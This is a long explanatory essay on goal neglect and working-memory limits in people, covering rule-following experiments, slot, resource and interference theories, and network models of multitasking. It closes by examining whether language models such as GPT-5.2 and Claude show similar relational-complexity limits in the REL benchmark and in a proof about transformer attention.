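People have trouble interpreting a three-way interaction, which means relating four variables at once, but they also fail to follow rules as simple as "a plus sign means watch the right-hand side." They may repeat such a rule correctly before and after a task, yet ignore it throughout the task itself. Psychologists call this goal neglect. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) used the term for disregarding a requirement that one has understood.

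*Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2018) recounts an extreme case that the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described in 1966. A patient with frontal lobe damage only had to press a button when a light came on. The patient could repeat the instruction but didn't press the button. Healthy people do something similar when a task has several new rules. They are often surprised and embarrassed when they recall the rule afterwards and realise they ignored it.

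### The letter-monitoring task

Duncan's group first studied goal neglect with a task in which people read letters aloud from a fast stream. In the version that Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017), in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, used, each trial takes about seven seconds:

1. The screen shows "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" for one second.
2. Ten pairs of characters appear one after another, each for a fifth of a second with an equal gap before the next. The participant reads out the letters on the chosen side and ignores any numbers.
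3. A plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second. Plus means watch the right from now on, and minus means watch the left.
4. Three more pairs appear.

Suppose a trial starts with "WATCH RIGHT" and the sign is a minus. The participant should switch to the left for the last three pairs, but someone who neglects the sign keeps reading from the right. On half of the trials the sign means stay on the same side, so ignoring it causes no error. Iveson and colleagues score each trial 1 if the participant reads more letters from the wrong side than from the correct side after the sign, 0 if the reverse is true, and 0.5 for a tie or silence. A person who never uses the sign therefore averages about 0.5, rather than the maximum of 1.

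According to Biondo, patients with frontal-lobe damage read the first part of each trial about as well as healthy people. They made many more errors after the sign, mostly by staying on the same side, and they didn't hesitate or correct themselves. They could still explain what the sign meant.

### Extra rules that never apply

In 2008, Duncan's group reported that people neglect a rule more often if the instructions contain other rules, even ones they know they won't need. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes one of the experiments. Participants saw pairs of numbers inside coloured shapes. They had to press a key on the side of the larger number if the shapes matched in either colour or form, but not both, and otherwise do nothing.

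Half of the participants also learned and practised a rule to add any numbers that appeared without shapes and say the total. The researchers then told this group that no such numbers would appear, and none did. Both groups then did the same task, but the group with the extra rule was much more likely to neglect one of the other rules. A common error was to press a key when the shapes matched in both ways, as if they had matched in only one.

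Another of the 2008 experiments used letter monitoring, with one block in which people read out letters and another in which they added up numbers. They ignored the plus or minus sign more often when they heard both sets of instructions at the start than when they heard each set just before its block. This would be weaker evidence on its own, because instructions heard just before a block are also fresher in memory, but the experiment with the shapes doesn't have that problem.

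Making the task itself harder while people were doing it did not have the same effect. Duncan's group concluded that people turn instructions into a "task model", a mental plan that holds all the rules and has limited room. As it fills up, some rules become too weak to control behaviour.

*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports a similar result. Participants learned two or four rules for each run of pictures, and a cue indicated which rule to use. They missed more targets in the runs with four rules, although they never had to apply more than one at a time.

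### The link with fluid intelligence

Goal neglect is most common in people with low scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) reported in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* that the correlation approached 0.6 in the 2008 experiments. They then asked whether following new rules is just another test of working memory.

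In one study, 88 participants aged 19 to 65 did two tasks with five rules each. Every display called for only one of the rules, and participants had just over two seconds to respond. Before starting, they answered questions about the rules until they got everything right. Even so, they responded correctly only 56% of the time on average. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a participant got fewer than 25% of its trials right, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases, the participant could still state the rule correctly at the end.

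Scores on the rule tasks correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence. The correlation didn't change when the researchers left out the rules that people could no longer describe, so forgetting doesn't explain the link. Four standard memory tests had lower correlations, from 0.35 for remembering words while doing sums to 0.45 for repeating a sequence of taps on a set of blocks.

The difference between the rule tasks and the tapping test was not statistically significant, and the tapping test was also much less reliable, which lowers its correlations with other measures. A standard correction for reliability raises the two figures to nearly the same level (0.69 and about 0.64), while the other three tests stay below 0.5. Following new rules is therefore different from holding words, digits or colours in mind, but it may share something with remembering a path through space. Duncan and colleagues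 suggest that people who do well on the tapping test notice patterns in the taps and use them to organise the sequence.

The 2012 experiment can't show how neglect grows with the number of rules, because everyone had five rules per task. It also can't show whether a rule's place in the instructions matters, because everyone heard the same rules in the same order. People neglected the second rule most often (42% of the time) and the last one least often (19%), but some rules may have been harder than others.

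### The same number of rules, divided differently

If the limit were a fixed number of rules, it wouldn't matter which part of a task the rules belonged to. Bhandari and Duncan tested this with 80 adults aged 38 to 69. Each task combined two sub-tasks, whose trials came in random order. In one sub-task, participants saw a motorbike with two letters under it and had to touch the lower-case letter, or the dot below that letter if there was one. In the other, they saw a book with two lines under it and had to touch the horizontal line, or both lines if a T appeared below it. These exceptions applied on a quarter of the trials, and the main measure was whether people followed them.

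Either sub-task could also have two extra rules for choosing one of four pictures. For the vehicles, a plus or minus sign in the centre showed which half of the screen to use, and participants had to choose the motorbike in that half, not the car. They made these choices correctly about 98% of the time. The extra rules are separable from the rule about the dot, since choosing the right picture doesn't limit what a person can do with the letters beneath it.

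Participants handled the exceptions correctly 92.4% of the time when the extra rules belonged to the other sub-task, but only 82.8% of the time when they belonged to the same one. Serious failures, in which someone got half or fewer of these trials right, rose from 3% to 12%. The total number of rules was the same in both cases, so a fixed limit on the total can't explain the difference. Extra rules in the other sub-task had little effect, although the researchers did find a small one on ordinary trials when they pooled their two experiments.

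People had up to 20 seconds to respond, so they neglected rules even without time pressure.

The order of the instructions didn't seem to matter. In the second experiment, 24 people heard all the rules for one sub-task and then all the rules for the other. Another 24 heard the rules for choosing a picture in both sub-tasks, then the rules for choosing a letter or line in both, and finally the rules for responding. The two groups performed about equally well, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a modest difference. When people in the second group repeated the rules, they often regrouped them by sub-task on their own. Performance apparently depends on which rules people use together rather than which they hear together.

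Bhandari and Duncan also looked at how serious failures began. Participants who failed this way gave the correct response about 40% of the time at first. Over the first ten or so trials, their accuracy fell almost to zero while one wrong response took over. They had known the rules when they started, but they practised the wrong behaviour until it became a habit.

In some blocks, Bhandari and Duncan removed the extra pictures from half of the trials in the longer sub-tasks, so that participants didn't have to choose a picture. Accuracy on the exceptions in the first experiment was 84.0% on these simplified trials and 81.4% on the full ones, which is not a significant difference. They take this as evidence that the complexity of the instructions causes neglect, rather than the demands of any one trial. But most of the early trials used the full display. Its demands could have helped form the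 wrong habit, and simplifying later trials would then have come too late to prevent it.

Some of these failures were not goal neglect in the strict sense. People ignored the cue altogether in only 17 of the 78 serious failures on the exceptions. In many others, they mixed up the two symbols or gave a response that belonged to another sub-task. In 32 of the 78, the participant's errors matched the rule they stated at the end, so they had misremembered it. They may have forgotten the rule during the task, or come to believe the wrong one after using it repeatedly. The researchers excluded these cases when they compared accuracy, so misremembered rules don't explain the difference between the sub-tasks.

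### When an extra rule does no harm

Iveson and colleagues added rules to the letter-monitoring task in three experiments with 243 adults. Some participants had only the usual three instructions: read out letters but not numbers, start on the side shown, and use the plus or minus sign. Others had one or two more, such as reading out only capital letters or ignoring anything in red. The extra instructions didn't significantly increase neglect in younger or older adults.

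This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. The extra rules applied to the same stream of letters as the sign, so by Bhandari and Duncan's account they should have made the sign easier to neglect. Iveson and colleagues suggest that people had trouble in 2008 because they had to keep two similar, partly overlapping sets of rules in mind at once, one for letters and one for numbers. But Bhandari and Duncan's two sub-tasks were also very similar, and adding rules to one did little harm to the other. A simpler possibility is that "ignore anything in red" adds too little to the task to matter, especially if nothing red ever appears, while Bhandari and Duncan's extra rules required two more decisions on every full trial.

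Among the older adults, slow reaction times predicted neglect, and fluid intelligence no longer did once the researchers took speed into account. The sign appears for only a fifth of a second and the next letters follow almost at once, so a slow person may not switch in time. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because in Bhandari and Duncan's first experiment, where people could take their time, accuracy on the exceptions still correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57.

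### Carrying out spoken commands

In the ruler-and-folder experiment, Jaroslawska and colleagues found that children remembered a series of spoken commands better when they performed the actions than when they repeated the words. Goal neglect might suggest the opposite, that repeating a rule is easier than carrying it out.

In these tests, a command gets harder with every step because each new action adds an object and a colour. A sequence of six actions contains 18 details, which the child has to keep in the right combinations and order. A child who leaves out the fifth action has probably lost it from working memory, which is a more ordinary failure than goal neglect.

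Children also did better if they acted out each command as they heard it. Repeating it aloud instead didn't help, so the benefit wasn't just from meeting the command twice. Yang, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of input and output modality on following instructions*, found that adults remembered short sequences better after watching someone demonstrate them than after hearing or reading them. Adding spoken instructions to the demonstration didn't help further.

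This is probably because people who expect to act start planning their movements while they listen, which gives them a second record of the command besides the words. Li, Allen and colleagues tested this in five experiments by having people make repetitive movements during the task (*Translating words into actions in working memory*, 2022). The movements reduced the advantage of acting over speaking, as expected if planned and repetitive movements draw on the same limited store.

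The two lines of research disagree about whether saying or doing is easier because their tasks require different things. A child who hears "touch the red ruler" can plan that movement immediately and make it as soon as the speaker stops. In letter monitoring, people can't plan their response to the sign this way because they don't know which sign will appear. They have to notice it while reading letters aloud and apply the rule without a reminder. When the experimenter later asks what the sign meant, the question reminds them of the rule.

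### Lost, too weak or never built in?

Goal neglect could happen because a person has forgotten a rule, because they remember it too weakly for it to affect their behaviour, or because they never built it into their plan for the task. Forgetting explains failures to follow spoken commands and the minority of neglected rules that people couldn't recall, but it can't explain why people neglected the majority, which they could still recall.

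The best evidence for weak activation comes from the Stroop task, which has only one main rule. People see the name of a colour and must name the colour of the ink instead of reading the word. Biondo describes experiments by Kane and Engle in which most of the words matched their ink, so reading the word usually gave the right answer. People with low working-memory capacity then made more errors on the few words that didn't match. When mismatches were common enough to keep reminding people of the rule, capacity predicted only how fast they responded. One rule can hardly have exceeded anyone's memory capacity, so people more likely stopped thinking about the rule when they rarely needed it.

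Everyday inattention also seems to matter. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* (Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris, 2016) found that adults who reported more inattention did worse on a test of goal neglect.

But the participants with serious failures in Bhandari and Duncan's experiments settled on one wrong response and kept giving it, whereas lapses alone would have produced scattered errors. This fits the third explanation better. People seem to work out a routine during the first few trials, and a rule that doesn't become part of it has no further influence, even though they remember the words. This would also explain why extra rules do more harm when they belong to the same sub-task, since people have to fit them into the same routine.

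This neglect probably has two causes. Biondo measured how people's errors clustered over time and concluded that early neglect mostly came from a badly built mental model of the task, while later neglect looked more like a failure to keep watching for the cue. Preschoolers showed a similar split in *When knowledge is not enough*. Those who neglected the first cue in a trial tended to have trouble holding back a response, while those who neglected a later cue tended to have trouble switching between sorting rules. Some children recovered after neglecting a cue.

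Adults, too, usually follow a neglected rule once someone draws their attention to it, according to Biondo's account of the 1996 experiments. That confirms the rule was still in memory, but the reminder could work by briefly strengthening the rule or by making the person revise their routine. *Once established, goal reminders provide long-lasting and cumulative benefits* reports that reminders had lasting benefits in the Stroop task for people with low working-memory capacity. A brief strengthening would have worn off, so the reminders may have changed how these people approached the task.

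## Why is the human limit so low?

People can store a lifetime of facts, but most can hold only about four new items in mind at once. Psychologists disagree about why. One theory is that memory has a few slots, another is that it has a limited resource to divide among items, and a third is that the items interfere with one another. These theories predict different effects when a person has to remember one more rule.

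### Slots, a shared resource or interference

Nelson Cowan proposed the limit of four in 2001, revising the seven that George Miller had suggested in 1956. In a slot theory, each slot holds one item well and anything left over is lost. A person can therefore remember every rule until the slots are full. After that, each additional rule means losing one rule completely while the others stay intact.

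The best-known evidence comes from a task that Luck and Vogel used in 1997. People look briefly at some coloured squares, wait about a second, then see the display again and say whether a square has changed colour. According to Frankland, Webb and colleagues, in *No Coincidence, George*, people are nearly perfect with up to three or four squares and then get much worse. Suppose someone has four slots, and guesses whenever the question is about a square that isn't in one of them. With n squares, where n is at least four, the chance of a correct answer is

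4/n + ½(1 − 4/n) = ½ + 2/n

which is 100% for four squares, 75% for eight and 67% for twelve.

Resource theories, which Ma, Husain and Bays reviewed in 2014, set no maximum number of items. People divide a limited resource among everything they are trying to remember, so each new item makes the others less precise. Bays and Husain found in 2008 that precision falls roughly as a power of the number of items:

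precision with n items = precision with one item × n⁻ᵏ

If k were 1, each of four items would get a quarter of the precision of a single one. Each added rule, even the second, should therefore make the memory of all the rules somewhat less precise. Someone who has to write 40 to 60 words might remember only that the text should be short. A less precise memory of "no commas" is harder to describe, though it might have less influence on what the person writes.

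The third theory, developed by Klaus Oberauer and others, is that items in memory disrupt one another. A person has to remember which item goes with which role. Psychologists call this link a binding, and similar bindings are easy to confuse. On this theory, the effect of an extra rule depends on how much it resembles the others. The typical error is a mix-up, such as touching the folder and picking up the ruler when told to touch the ruler and pick up the folder.

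*Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (Musslick and Cohen, 2021) describes a model that shows how a low limit could arise. Each visual item has its own small network, and these all connect at random to one large network that keeps them active. Two items disrupt each other if their patterns overlap in the large network, so the model doesn't need a fixed number of slots to produce a limit.

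Interference explains Bhandari and Duncan's results on goal neglect better than a slot theory does, because adding rules to a sub-task mainly hurt performance on that same sub-task, and many participants mixed up symbols or responses. A slot theorist could reply that each sub-task was a chunk, but would then need an independent way to identify chunks.

None of these theories explains why people usually manage only one demanding task at a time. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues point out in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* that this limit is lower than any estimate of working memory capacity. If working memory holds several items, it should have room for the instructions for two tasks.

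### Two tasks in a small network

In 1975, Shaffer asked people to type text they saw while repeating speech they heard. With a little practice, they did this reasonably well. He then asked them to type the speech while reading the text aloud, and they found it almost impossible even after a lot of practice. Both pairs of tasks used the eyes, ears, hands and voice, so a limit on the number of tasks can't explain the difference. Musslick and colleagues argue that each task in the second pair needs the brain's representations of both spelling and sound, and that the two tasks need them for different words.

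They show how such collisions arise with a small neural network. Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink. The network can name the ink colour, read the word aloud, press a key for the colour, or press a key for the word. In one design, a pair of units represents the ink colour (red or green), another pair represents the word, and both pairs connect to speech and to the keys. These four units are enough for all four tasks. In the other design, each task has its own pair, so the network needs eight units.

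Now suppose that the network has to name the ink colour and press the key for the word at the same time. It must turn on the units for colour and for words, and allow both speech and key presses. If each active connection adds 1 to the response it leads to, the responses receive this support:

| Response | Shared units | Separate units |
|---|---|---|
| Say "red" (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| Say "green" | 1 | 0 |
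| Press the red key | 1 | 0 |
| Press the green key (correct) | 1 | 1 |

The two tasks have different inputs and outputs, but in the network with shared units, turning them both on also turns on reading the word aloud and pressing a key for the colour. Nothing in the network then determines which response to give. Reading is a well-practised habit, so a person in this position would probably read the word and say "green."

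The same network can do either task alone by turning off the units it doesn't need. Musslick and colleagues therefore argue that the brain works on one task at a time to avoid interference between tasks, not because its control system has run out of capacity. Even separate units can't prevent every conflict. Nobody can name the colour and read the word aloud at the same moment, because both tasks need the voice.

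If the word GREEN were in green ink, both pathways would support the same answers and sharing units would do no harm. In separate simulations, Musslick and Cohen found that the damage from shared units depends on how much the tasks conflict. This resembles the difference between interacting rules that agree and those that favor different responses.

Musslick and colleagues describe simulations by Feng and others of networks with up to 1,000 pathways, in which the number worth using at once hardly grew with the size of the network. Even modest overlap between pathways limited that number to about 10 to 30 for a wide range of settings. The simulations predict a limit that extra neurons wouldn't remove, but that limit is far higher than the one or two demanding tasks that people can manage at once.

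### What a network gains by sharing

Shared units make learning faster, because practice on one task also improves the representations that other tasks use. For a simplified network whose units only add and multiply, Musslick and colleagues derived the relation

t² ∝ kQ/M

Here t is the number of training steps, Q is the largest number of tasks the network can do at once, M is the number of tasks that use the same kind of input, and k depends on details such as the learning rate. If four tasks use each kind of input, a network that can do all four at once (on different inputs) takes twice as long to train as a network that can do only one at a time.

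The argument also depends on how much a person gains from learning quickly now compared with having more capacity later, because doubling the training time seems reasonable if it allows four tasks at once. Musslick and colleagues simulated an agent that chose between shared and separate units over 1,000 trials. On 70% of the trials it had only one task to do, when separate units had no advantage. Over a broad range of settings, the agent preferred to learn quickly and do its tasks one at a time. In one case, separate units took twice as long to learn and became worthwhile only when each step of waiting removed about three-quarters of a task's reward.

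The paper calls the agent's preference for early rewards in that case weak, but the preference made a reward on the last trial worth only about 7% as much as one on the first. A more patient agent, or one that often had several tasks, would have more reason to choose separate units. The simulation shows that a low limit can be a sensible choice, but it is much weaker evidence that this is why human brains have the limit.

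The learning advantage also depends on the tasks being related. In more realistic simulations, a bias towards sharing sped up learning when tasks used the same input features. When tasks shared 80% or none of their features, the bias didn't clearly help learning, but it still made simultaneous performance worse. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports the same trade-off in deeper networks that process images. Even the network that started with no overlap between its tasks made some errors when it did them together, so sharing may not be the only cause.

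Recordings published in 2025 provide evidence that real brains share representations between tasks. Monkeys switched between three related tasks, and their neurons used shared patterns of activity for the features they saw and the movements they made. Because the monkeys did only one task at a time, the recordings don't test whether sharing limits how many tasks they can do at once.

### A test with people

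Musslick and colleagues tested their theory on 21 people, using colour words that appeared in different inks and positions. Participants practised naming the ink colour, pressing a key for the word's position, and pressing a key for the word itself. They then named the ink colour while pressing a key for either the position or the word. The theory predicts that combining ink naming with the word task is harder, because people would learn the word task using their existing representations of words and so start to read the word aloud.

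When the word and the ink didn't match, people got both answers right on 72% of trials if the key was for the position, but on only 11% if the key was for the word. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. The 72% and 11% averages come from the paper's text, while its table lists 81% and 10%.

Even when the word and ink matched, people succeeded on only 28% of trials with the word task (33% in the table). There should be no collision on these trials, at least in the small network described above, so something else must have contributed. Participants were supposed to answer within 0.85 seconds, and pressing the key for a word took them more than 0.7 seconds when they did that task alone. They were also less accurate on it than on either of the other two single tasks.

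To allow for such differences, the researchers compared how long people took to do both tasks together with how long they took to do each alone. By this measure, the word task caused more interference than the position task among the fastest and slowest responses, but about the same amount in between. The experiment supports the prediction, though the low scores probably exaggerate the effect of sharing.

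The theory also predicts that long practice on two tasks together will separate their representations. In Musslick and colleagues' simulations, networks developed separate units when most of their training involved doing conflicting tasks at the same time. The experiment didn't include enough practice to test this in people. Musslick and Cohen cite other research in which people whose brain activity for two tasks became more distinct also improved more at doing them together.

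Critics of earlier theories complained that a researcher could propose a new shared resource whenever two tasks interfered. Musslick and colleagues reply that researchers can measure sharing in a network by comparing its activity during each task alone, then use that to predict which pairs will interfere. This answers the complaint for simulated networks, but in the experiment with people, they inferred sharing from the same kind of interference it was supposed to explain.

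### Codes that can be reused

Frankland and colleagues make a related argument about memory. The title of their paper is a reply to Miller, who noticed that people could remember about seven digits, identify about seven tones, and judge the number of dots at a glance up to about seven. Miller suspected that the similarity was a coincidence, but Frankland and colleagues think all three limits result from codes that let people deal with things they have never seen before.

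A brain that can distinguish 256 colours and 256 positions would need 65,536 codes to have one for every combination, but only 512 to have one for each colour and one for each position. Separate codes like these are compositional, meaning that the brain can combine familiar parts to represent something new. They can also make learning much easier. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that separates objects from their roles and can learn a pattern such as "same, different, same" from as few as four examples.

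The problem comes when there are several items. A red square on the left and a green one on the right use the same four codes as a green square on the left and a red one on the right. To tell the two displays apart, the brain has to bind each colour to its position. In an earlier version of the paper, Frankland, Webb and Cohen called this kind of difficulty the "curse of compositionality."

Binding isn't enough, because useful codes also represent similar things in similar ways. Someone who knows that red berries are poisonous should be wary of orange ones, and it helps if the codes for red and orange are alike. But that similarity also makes them easier to confuse.

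Suppose there are 1,000 colours, each with a code of 1,000 bits. If the codes don't have to reflect similarity, every pair can differ in 500 places, and the brain could still identify a colour after noise had flipped 249 bits. If the codes are evenly spaced along a line, neighbours differ in only about one place, and a single flipped bit can turn one colour into another. (The paper's formula gives about 991 places for the first case. That is impossible for 1,000 binary codes of this length, but 500 still leaves an enormous difference.)

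More items make confusion more likely, because one of them may be close to the item the person wants. In the paper's simulation, the chance of retrieving an item with value i in response to a cue with value p is proportional to

exp(−2|i − p|/μ)

where μ sets how far similarity spreads. If μ is 16 and only two items are in memory, the right one wins 53% of the time when the other is one step away, 88% when it is 16 steps away, and almost always when it is 64 steps away. With all 256 values in memory, the formula would transmit about 2.6 bits of information, enough to identify about six items reliably. Halving μ adds about one bit and so doubles that number.

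The predicted limit therefore depends on the choice of μ. Frankland and colleagues compared different values using a second test, in which the simulation had to pick which of two items was more like a new one. The simulation did best on this test when similarity spread fairly widely. But as similarity spread more widely, the simulation's ability to identify items fell to about three bits or less, however many items were in memory.

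The trade-off disappears without noise, because even a tiny difference in similarity is enough to compare two items. An earlier version of the simulation had no added noise, and the trade-off came from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. The researchers treat this accident as support for their argument, since no physical system is perfectly precise. This is reasonable, but it means the limit comes from similar codes and noise together. They say very little noise is enough, and promise the full analysis in a later version.

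### Prediction or explanation after the fact?

Frankland and colleagues also built a neural network that links features such as colour and position. It was nearly perfect with up to three or four coloured squares and then got much worse, as people did in Luck and Vogel's task. But its precision fell gradually as squares were added, as Bays and Husain found in people. Interference between similar codes can therefore produce both the main evidence for slots and the main evidence for a divisible resource, so neither result is enough to choose between the theories. The researchers got similar results when they stored the links as tensor products, the method Halford and colleagues used.

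The network also reproduced the limits on identifying tones and judging numbers of dots. Psychologists had known about these limits for decades, so the theory fits them but did not predict them. Even so, the match is more impressive than a curve fitted to the answers, because the researchers based the codes on separate measurements of how well people distinguish positions, colours and tones. However, they had to assume that the brain represents colour and number with the same kind of code that other researchers had found for location.

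The theory explains chunking well. With practice, people can form a dedicated code for a combination that occurs often, and they are less likely to confuse such codes. Miller was puzzled that people could remember seven words almost as easily as seven digits, though the words carry about three times as much information. If each familiar word has its own code, the number of codes matters more than the amount of information in them.

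Sathe, Pavlick and Frank, in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, use computer models to argue that learning can also limit working memory, even where the brain's anatomy would allow more. On this view, people might hold few items because managing many is hard to learn, whether or not the items have similar codes.

### Do artificial networks face the same trade-off?

Musslick and Cohen think that the conflict between learning quickly and doing several tasks at once applies to artificial networks as well as brains. Their simulations use artificial networks, so the conflict does occur in some. But most of these networks are tiny, and each task only matches one kind of input to one kind of response. A reviewer for the journal eLife described the networks in a formal analysis by Petri, Musslick and Cohen as toys.

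A later version of *No Coincidence, George* extends the argument to modern machine learning. Language models have many parameters and generalise well, so if they also had low limits, a shortage of units would be an unlikely cause. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, by Campbell, Rane and colleagues, documents binding failures in models that process images.

The argument applies less directly to a transformer that reads a list of rules. Musslick and colleagues' small network has only one set of units for words, so two tasks have to compete for it. A transformer gives each token its own list of numbers, so it can represent "red" in one rule and "green" in another without either replacing the other.

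Collisions are more likely when the transformer chooses its next token, because information from all the relevant rules has to combine in a single list of numbers. If several rules affect the same word, their effects could overlap there much as they do in the small network. GPT-5.5's success with thousands of required words doesn't rule this out, since it could have handled the words a few at a time.

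## Do language models have a capacity limit like the human one?

A model that handles thousands of required words a few at a time may still have a limit on how many things it can relate in one step. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) looks for such a limit using Halford's relational complexity, the number of variables that must be related at once in the hardest step of a task. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 puzzles in algebra, biology and chemistry, and concluded that relational complexity predicts failure better than problem size does.

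### Number puzzles with hidden rules

Each algebra puzzle is a grid of numbers with one missing. The model has to work out the rule and choose the missing number from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. One grid has the rows "723, 38, 761", "152, 204, 356" and "233, 279, ?". The last number in each row is the sum of the first two, so the answer is 512.

The table gives the results, with complexity as the paper counts it. The last three puzzles use a stack of grids.

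| Hidden rule | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every number in a row is the same, or changes by a fixed amount | 1 or 2 | Nearly perfect, and still 91% on 30-by-30 grids |
| Every row has the same n numbers in a different order | n | At 30 by 30, Claude and Gemini are at chance and GPT-5.2 has lost nearly 40% |
| The last number in a row of n is a sum of the others | n | At 9 by 9, GPT-5.2 gets 21% and the others are at chance |
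| Each number is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64% on small stacks, 77–87% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50% on small stacks, 53–64% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | About 12% at every size |

Allowing more reasoning barely helped. When the researchers raised the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude on two of the puzzle types. With 125 puzzles of each type and size, each gain amounts to two to four more puzzles solved, which could easily be chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the models are limited by how many things they can relate rather than how many steps they can take.

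### Would Halford count the variables this way?

Halford's count depends on the easiest way of doing the task. You can add up a row of nine numbers by keeping a running total and adding one number at a time. Each step relates three variables (the old total, the next number and the new total), however long the row is. By this count, a complexity of nine is much too high for this task.

The researchers use the same reasoning themselves in a chemistry task where the model has to say whether all the molecules on a list have the same chemical formula. They assign this a complexity of 2 however long the list is, because the model can check the molecules one at a time. Accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with fifty. If checking molecules in turn keeps the complexity at 2, adding numbers in turn should keep it low as well.

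A different difficulty does grow with the length of the row, because the model has to discover the rule before it can apply it. In the row-sum puzzle, each column except the last has a hidden plus or minus sign, so the last number might be the first minus the second plus the third. Nine columns have eight signs to find and 256 possible patterns, and the number of patterns rises to about 537 million with thirty columns. A clever solver can find the rule without trying every pattern, but the search still takes longer as columns are added.

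Several results suggest that finding the rule is the main obstacle. On the puzzle with reordered rows, Claude often kept returning to the same few possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it usually chose the right one and almost always found the missing number. Larger stacks also improved accuracy on the puzzles with four or five numbers to add, as we would expect if they give the model more examples of the rule.

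The row-sum puzzle was hard even when small. With five-digit numbers in a 3-by-3 grid, GPT-5.2 was right 25% of the time and Claude 21%, although these puzzles have only two hidden signs and one addition or subtraction, an operation both models can do. The paper gives the puzzle with neighbours a complexity of 6, but the published method for generating it uses only four neighbours. All three models were at chance on this puzzle, yet they did well on the other puzzle that adds four numbers.

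Even if the counts are too high, the algebra results show that models have trouble discovering a rule with many parts, at least within 16,384 tokens. The results don't show how many variables a model can relate at once. To measure that, researchers would need to tell the model the rule and then vary how many numbers it must consider together.

The high counts might be fairer for a model that has to answer immediately, because it can't write out a running total and has to combine all the numbers within its layers.

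### Finding every member of a group

The main biology task gives the model DNA sequences from many taxa (species or other groups of organisms) and a tree showing how they are related. Some distantly related taxa share a stretch of DNA that they didn't inherit from a recent common ancestor. The model has to name all of these taxa. Average accuracy fell from 35% with 4 such taxa to 1% with 25.

The researchers also tested whether other features of the problem could explain the decline. The number of matching taxa accounted for 24% of the explainable variance in Claude's results, 32% in Gemini's and 44% in GPT-5.2's. The next most important feature accounted for 7%, 17% and 6%, respectively.

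However, an answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right taxa, so this is an all-rules rate. A model that independently finds each taxon 77% of the time will find all 4 taxa on a short list 35% of the time, but all 25 on a long list only 0.14% of the time. The models did better than that on long lists, so multiplying the probabilities is enough to explain the fall from 35% to 1%. This multiplication would also make the number of taxa explain a lot of the variance, even if the models found each taxon equally well on long and short lists.

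The same calculation fits another test, in which the researchers told a model to work through the task in four steps. The predictions below start from the accuracy with 4 taxa and assume that every taxon is equally easy to find. They leave out errors from naming taxa that don't belong.

| Matching taxa | Ordinary prompt | Predicted | Stepwise prompt | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | – | 65% | – |
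| 10 | 15% | 14% | 25% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 0.7% | 5% | 7% |

All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, so each cell probably had only about 20 questions, and the predictions are as close as we could expect with so few questions. The researchers argue that the stepwise prompt stops helping because the model can't maintain so many bindings in parallel. But the prompt would also stop making a visible difference if the model simply had more chances to miss something. Gemini's typical error was to find only part of the group.

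A second biology task is closer to the experiment in which academics interpreted graphs of interactions. GPT-5.2 was given data on how well a protein worked with every combination of two to six mutations, then chose the best description of how the mutations affect one another. It was right 77% to 83% of the time with two mutations, depending on the protein, and 16% to 35% of the time with three. Accuracy rose to between 40% and 47% with four mutations, then fell to between 7% and 16% with five or six, below the 25% expected from guessing.

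A model that had only lost track of the mutations should score about 25%, so a lower score suggests that its answers differed consistently from the answer key. In the key, any interaction smaller than 12% of the range of measurements counts as no interaction, but the published example prompt doesn't mention this threshold. In that example, adding the effects of two mutations predicts a value of 0.60, and the measured value is 0.57. Under the researchers' threshold, the mutations count as independent, but "lower than predicted" is also an option and is literally true.

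### Why attention finds pairs more easily than triples

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) also gives a mathematical argument that transformers have trouble relating three things at once. It compares two tasks that each start with a list of N whole numbers between 1 and M. In pair matching, the model has to determine, for each number, whether the list contains another that can be added to it to give a multiple of M. In triple matching, it has to determine whether the list contains two others that can.

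One attention head can do pair matching. Imagine each number x as an angle, θ = 2πx/M, on a clock face with M hours. The head gives one number the query (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) and another the key (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ). Multiplying and adding gives

cos θᵢ cos θⱼ − sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = cos(θᵢ + θⱼ)

which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the two numbers add up to a multiple of M. If the head multiplies these scores by a large constant, nearly all of its attention goes to the matches. A blank token, which always scores as well as a perfect match, collects the attention when there are none. Sanford and colleagues proved that this works for a list of any length with queries and keys of just three numbers each, provided M grows no faster than a power of N and the precision of the arithmetic grows with the logarithm of M.

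For triple matching, they proved that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large N and every M ≥ N + 1, no transformer with one attention layer can solve the task on all lists if

m × p × H ≤ cN / log log N

Here m is the length of the queries and keys, p is the number of bits of precision, and H is the number of heads. Since log log N grows extremely slowly, the layer must grow almost in proportion to the list.

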